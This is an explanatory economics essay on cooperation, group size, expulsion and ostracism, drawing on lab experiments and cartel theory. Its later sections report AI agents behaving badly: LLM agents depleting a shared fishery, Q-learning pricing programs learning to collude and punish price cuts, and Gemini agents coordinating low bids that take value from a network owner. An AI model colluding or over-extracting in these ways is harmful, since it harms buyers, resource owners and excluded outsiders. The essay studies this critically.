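Most experiments on group size change the incentives along with the number of players. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, avoided this in an experiment with 142 participants in Düsseldorf, who played in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. In the basic game, whatever the group size, each player earned 14 points if everyone cooperated and 10 if everyone defected, while a lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator 6. When only some of the others cooperated, a player's payoff depended on their share, so one defector among eight others lowered it by an eighth as much as a defecting partner did in a pair.

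Because these payoffs stay the same, so does the minimum discount factor for grim trigger, which is 0.5 in the basic game. In another version, a lone defector earned 22 points and the minimum was two-thirds. Players could change their move at any moment, and each game ended at a random time, after one minute on average. They could see how many others were cooperating, but in groups larger than two they couldn't tell who was defecting.

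When players had to choose between full cooperation and full defection, the average cooperation rate fell steadily from 57.2% in pairs to 13.2% in groups of nine. With experience, pairs and groups of three cooperated more, but larger groups did not. Groups of four or more hardly ever got everyone to cooperate at once. Players who could also choose any level of cooperation in between cooperated much less, even though this option might have let them build trust gradually.

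Because the incentives didn't change, Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to uncertainty about the other players. Suppose each player starts by cooperating with probability 0.8, and everyone stops cooperating after the first defection. A cooperator in a pair then has an 80% chance of lasting cooperation. In a group of nine, all eight others have to cooperate, so the chance is about 17%.

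In the version where a lone defector earned 22 points, however, cooperation was lower to begin with, and group size had no statistically significant effect. The players also couldn't refuse or remove anyone, so the experiment measures the problem that choosing members would have to solve.

### Groups that can expel their members

In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) let students at Brown University vote members out of their group. Sixteen students each received 10 tokens a round for 15 rounds. Each token a student put into the common pot gave 0.2 tokens to each of the 16, so the student lost 0.8 tokens and the group gained 2.2 overall. Everyone could see what each of the others had contributed.

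Without voting, the students contributed 67% of their tokens in the first round and 8% in the last. In other sessions, or later in the same ones, students could vote to expel someone after every round but the last. If at least half the group voted against a student, that student spent the remaining rounds in a second group, with only 5 tokens a round and no share of the first group's pot. When students who had already played without voting got the vote, contributions started at 83% and approached 98% by the twelfth round. They expelled an average of 4.5 of the 16. Groups that had the vote from the start expelled an average of 2.25, and 1.25 when they played again. Every student they expelled was among the lowest contributors at the time.

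The threat of expulsion worked, and contributions fell sharply in the last round, when nobody could vote. But carrying out the threat made no financial sense. Expelled students had contributed about 6 tokens on average in the round before they left, worth 1.2 tokens to each of the others. Each successful vote also cost the voter a quarter of a token. Students who cared only about money, and knew that the others did too, would never have voted to expel anyone. Some were probably annoyed enough to do it anyway.

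Choosing members in advance can also work. In an experiment reported in *Voluntary Association in Public Goods Experiments* (Page, Putterman and Unel, 2005), people ranked those they wanted to be grouped with. The best contributors ended up together, and contributions rose. But Cinyabuguma and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which anyone could join any group without its members' consent. Little cooperation lasted, because free riders could follow cooperative players who left to form a new group.

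All of these groups could keep outsiders from sharing the pot. Clubs and business partnerships can do this too, but Cinyabuguma and colleagues note that expulsion cannot stop people from free riding on goods like national defense and clean air.

### Language models sharing a fishery

Fishermen on the same lake can't avoid a greedy neighbor by refusing to deal with him. In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues tested language models in this situation with a simulation called GovSim. Agents alternate between deciding how much to catch and discussing what to do, according to *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). The simulation covers up to 12 months but stops early if the fish run out.

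Suppose the lake can hold 100 tons of fish, and whatever the agents leave doubles by the next month. Five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If one of them takes 20 and the others keep taking 10, the stock falls to 80 tons after a month and 40 after two, and runs out in the third. The greedy agent catches at most 60 tons, half of what it would have caught in a year at 10 tons a month. An agent that looked ahead would hold back even if it cared only about itself.

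*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models in the original study kept the resource going, and that most failures came from poor reasoning about long-term consequences. Larger commercial models survived more often, according to *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026). But *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites later experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation. An agent that understands the value of restraint can also see that it would gain by leaving the restraint to others.

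Rules can help when there are enough fish. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents could propose rules and vote on them, and the program enforced the winning rules. With plenty of fish, self-government raised the share of runs in which the whole community survived by 22.5 percentage points. It brought no such advantage when the lake could not feed all five, because the agents then had to decide who would go without, even if they all agreed to limit their catch.

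### Why more sellers break up a cartel

For sellers, a high price is also a shared good. Each seller benefits if the others keep their prices up, but can gain by charging slightly less than they do. Competition helps keep sellers honest with buyers, but it also makes it harder for sellers to keep an agreement with each other.

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, work out the limit for n firms that sell the same product at the same cost. If all of them charge the agreed price, they split a profit of π each period. A firm that charges slightly less takes every customer and collects almost all of π once. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody earns anything. Keeping the agreement pays if

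(π/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ π, so δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

A new firm in a cartel makes cheating more tempting because each member then has a smaller share of future profits to lose and can take more customers from the others.

Secrecy also helps a cheat. If the others take a month longer to notice the price cut, the cheat collects π twice, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 1 − 1/n.

| Sellers | Lowest discount factor if rivals notice at once | Lowest discount factor if they take a month longer |
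|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, an agreement can hold among at most ten sellers if everyone can see all the prices, and at most five if a price cut stays hidden for an extra month. Public prices help buyers compare offers, but they also help a cartel catch members who cheat.

The formula depends on the details of this simple market. Martínez-Martínez and Normann point to other standard models in which firms need less patience to collude when there are more of them. The real estate brokers who boycotted discounters could also keep fees high in a crowded market, because they needed one another to complete a sale. Sellers who don't depend on each other usually can't expel a price cutter.

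### When a failure to cooperate is good news

*How competition works*, from CORE Econ's economics textbook, gives an example in which a third firm creates a prisoner's dilemma. A product costs 1 dollar to make. Buyers take 60 units if the price is 4 dollars and 72 if it is 2. Two firms that both charge 4 dollars earn a profit of 90 dollars each. If one of them drops to 2 dollars, it sells all 72 units but earns only 72 dollars, so neither wants to cut its price. With three firms, each earns only 60 dollars at the high price, while a firm that cuts its price alone still earns 72. All three therefore cut their prices and earn 24 dollars each.

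The firms lose 108 dollars between them. But buyers save 120 dollars on the 60 units they would have bought anyway, and they also gain something from the 12 extra units. Anyone who counted only the sellers' payoffs would see a failure of cooperation, although buyers gain more than the sellers lose. A higher cooperation rate is therefore good overall only if people outside the game don't lose more than the players gain.

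### Agents that learn to keep prices up or bids down

Pricing software can reach such agreements without anyone telling it to. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple Q-learning programs often learned to charge high prices and to punish price cuts. Two programs gained about 85% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have earned. That share fell to 64% with three programs and was still 56% with four.

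Language models can also cooperate against the other side of a market. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents running on Gemini Pro bid for shares of a network's capacity. Each agent paid its bid and received capacity in proportion to it. In the version with two identical agents, the whole capacity was worth 2 points to either one. Selfish agents would each bid 0.5, get half the capacity and keep 0.5 points. If both bid 0.1, each would still get half but keep 0.9 points.

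An agent that raised its bid to 0.35 while the other stayed at 0.1 would keep about 1.21 points and leave the other with 0.34. The low bids are therefore the cooperative move in a prisoner's dilemma. The agents bid selfishly when Yao and colleagues told them to consider only the current round. With other instructions, the agents lowered their bids together over repeated games of ten rounds. But those instructions explained that low bids would help them both, and advised them to punish an opponent who bid high. The experiment shows that the models could carry out such a plan, but it is weaker evidence that they would come up with it themselves.

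Yao and colleagues describe the low bids as the best outcome for social welfare, but they count only the bidders' welfare. The network's owner would receive 0.2 points instead of 1, and the two agents would gain the 0.8 points the owner lost. The capacity would go to the same users as before. With more than two agents, cooperation succeeded when each agent could see what every other agent had done, but failed when they saw only the total.

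Ten sellers may also act like fewer than ten if they use the same software. Suppose two pricing services each set prices for five of them and maximize their clients' joint profit. The minimum discount factor then falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the same as for two firms. In 2024 the United States government sued RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents, accusing it of using landlords' private data to help them avoid competing. RealPage agreed in 2025 to limit its use of such data.

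### People outside the deal

Partners can also be honest with each other while harming somebody else. Suppose a factory pays a hauler to remove barrels of waste. Proper disposal costs the hauler 50 dollars a barrel. Dumping the waste in a river costs 10 dollars a barrel but does 100 dollars of damage downstream. If factories choose the cheapest hauler that reliably collects the barrels, a hauler that dumps them gets the work. Adding more haulers only makes it harder for those that dispose of waste properly to stay in business.

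Tullock's penalty is that a trader loses the people he wants to deal with next. The hauler doesn't want to deal with anyone downstream, so they have nothing to withhold from him. They could boycott the factory's products, but each boycotter would give up something she wanted, while everyone along the river shared the benefit. This makes a boycott hard to organize for the same reason as the dike.

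Refusing to deal with people can also keep a harmful custom alive. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989), in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, describe six people who play two rounds. If all of them follow a custom, each earns 25 points a round, and if all ignore it, each earns 100. Without ostracism, everyone ignores the custom and each earns 200 over the two rounds. But if the others expel anyone who breaks the custom in the first round, a lone rebel earns 40 and then loses 150, for a total of −110, while a conformist earns 25 and then 100, for a total of 125. Everyone may therefore follow the custom in the first round, even though they would all be better off without it. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen suggest that employers might similarly refuse to hire Black workers because they fear that other traders would shun them for hiring them.

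### Those whom nobody will accept

A trader who has done nothing wrong may also find no partners. In the parcel game, a partner who is honest with probability p is worth 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1 points, to an honest trader in their first exchange. Anyone with at least a one-in-three chance of being honest is worth dealing with if there is nobody better. Suppose that traders know only which town a stranger comes from, and that 90% of people from one town are honest and 80% from the other. A stranger from the first town is worth 1.7 points and one from the second 1.4. If there are enough people from the first town, nobody deals with the second, so the honest majority there can't build a record that would prove their honesty.

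A trader from the second town could offer 0.3 points in advance to make up the difference, if he can spare them. But someone whom everybody refuses, whatever he offers, has no future trade to lose and so no selfish reason to be honest. At Brown, most of the students who were voted out soon stopped contributing. Their new groups were too small for contributions to be worthwhile, and nobody could vote them back in.

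AI agents could make such exclusion more complete. If every lender uses the same model, and it wrongly rejects the same 5% of sound borrowers each time, those borrowers can't get a loan anywhere. They also can't start again under a new identity, as the owner of a rejected agent often can by opening a new account.
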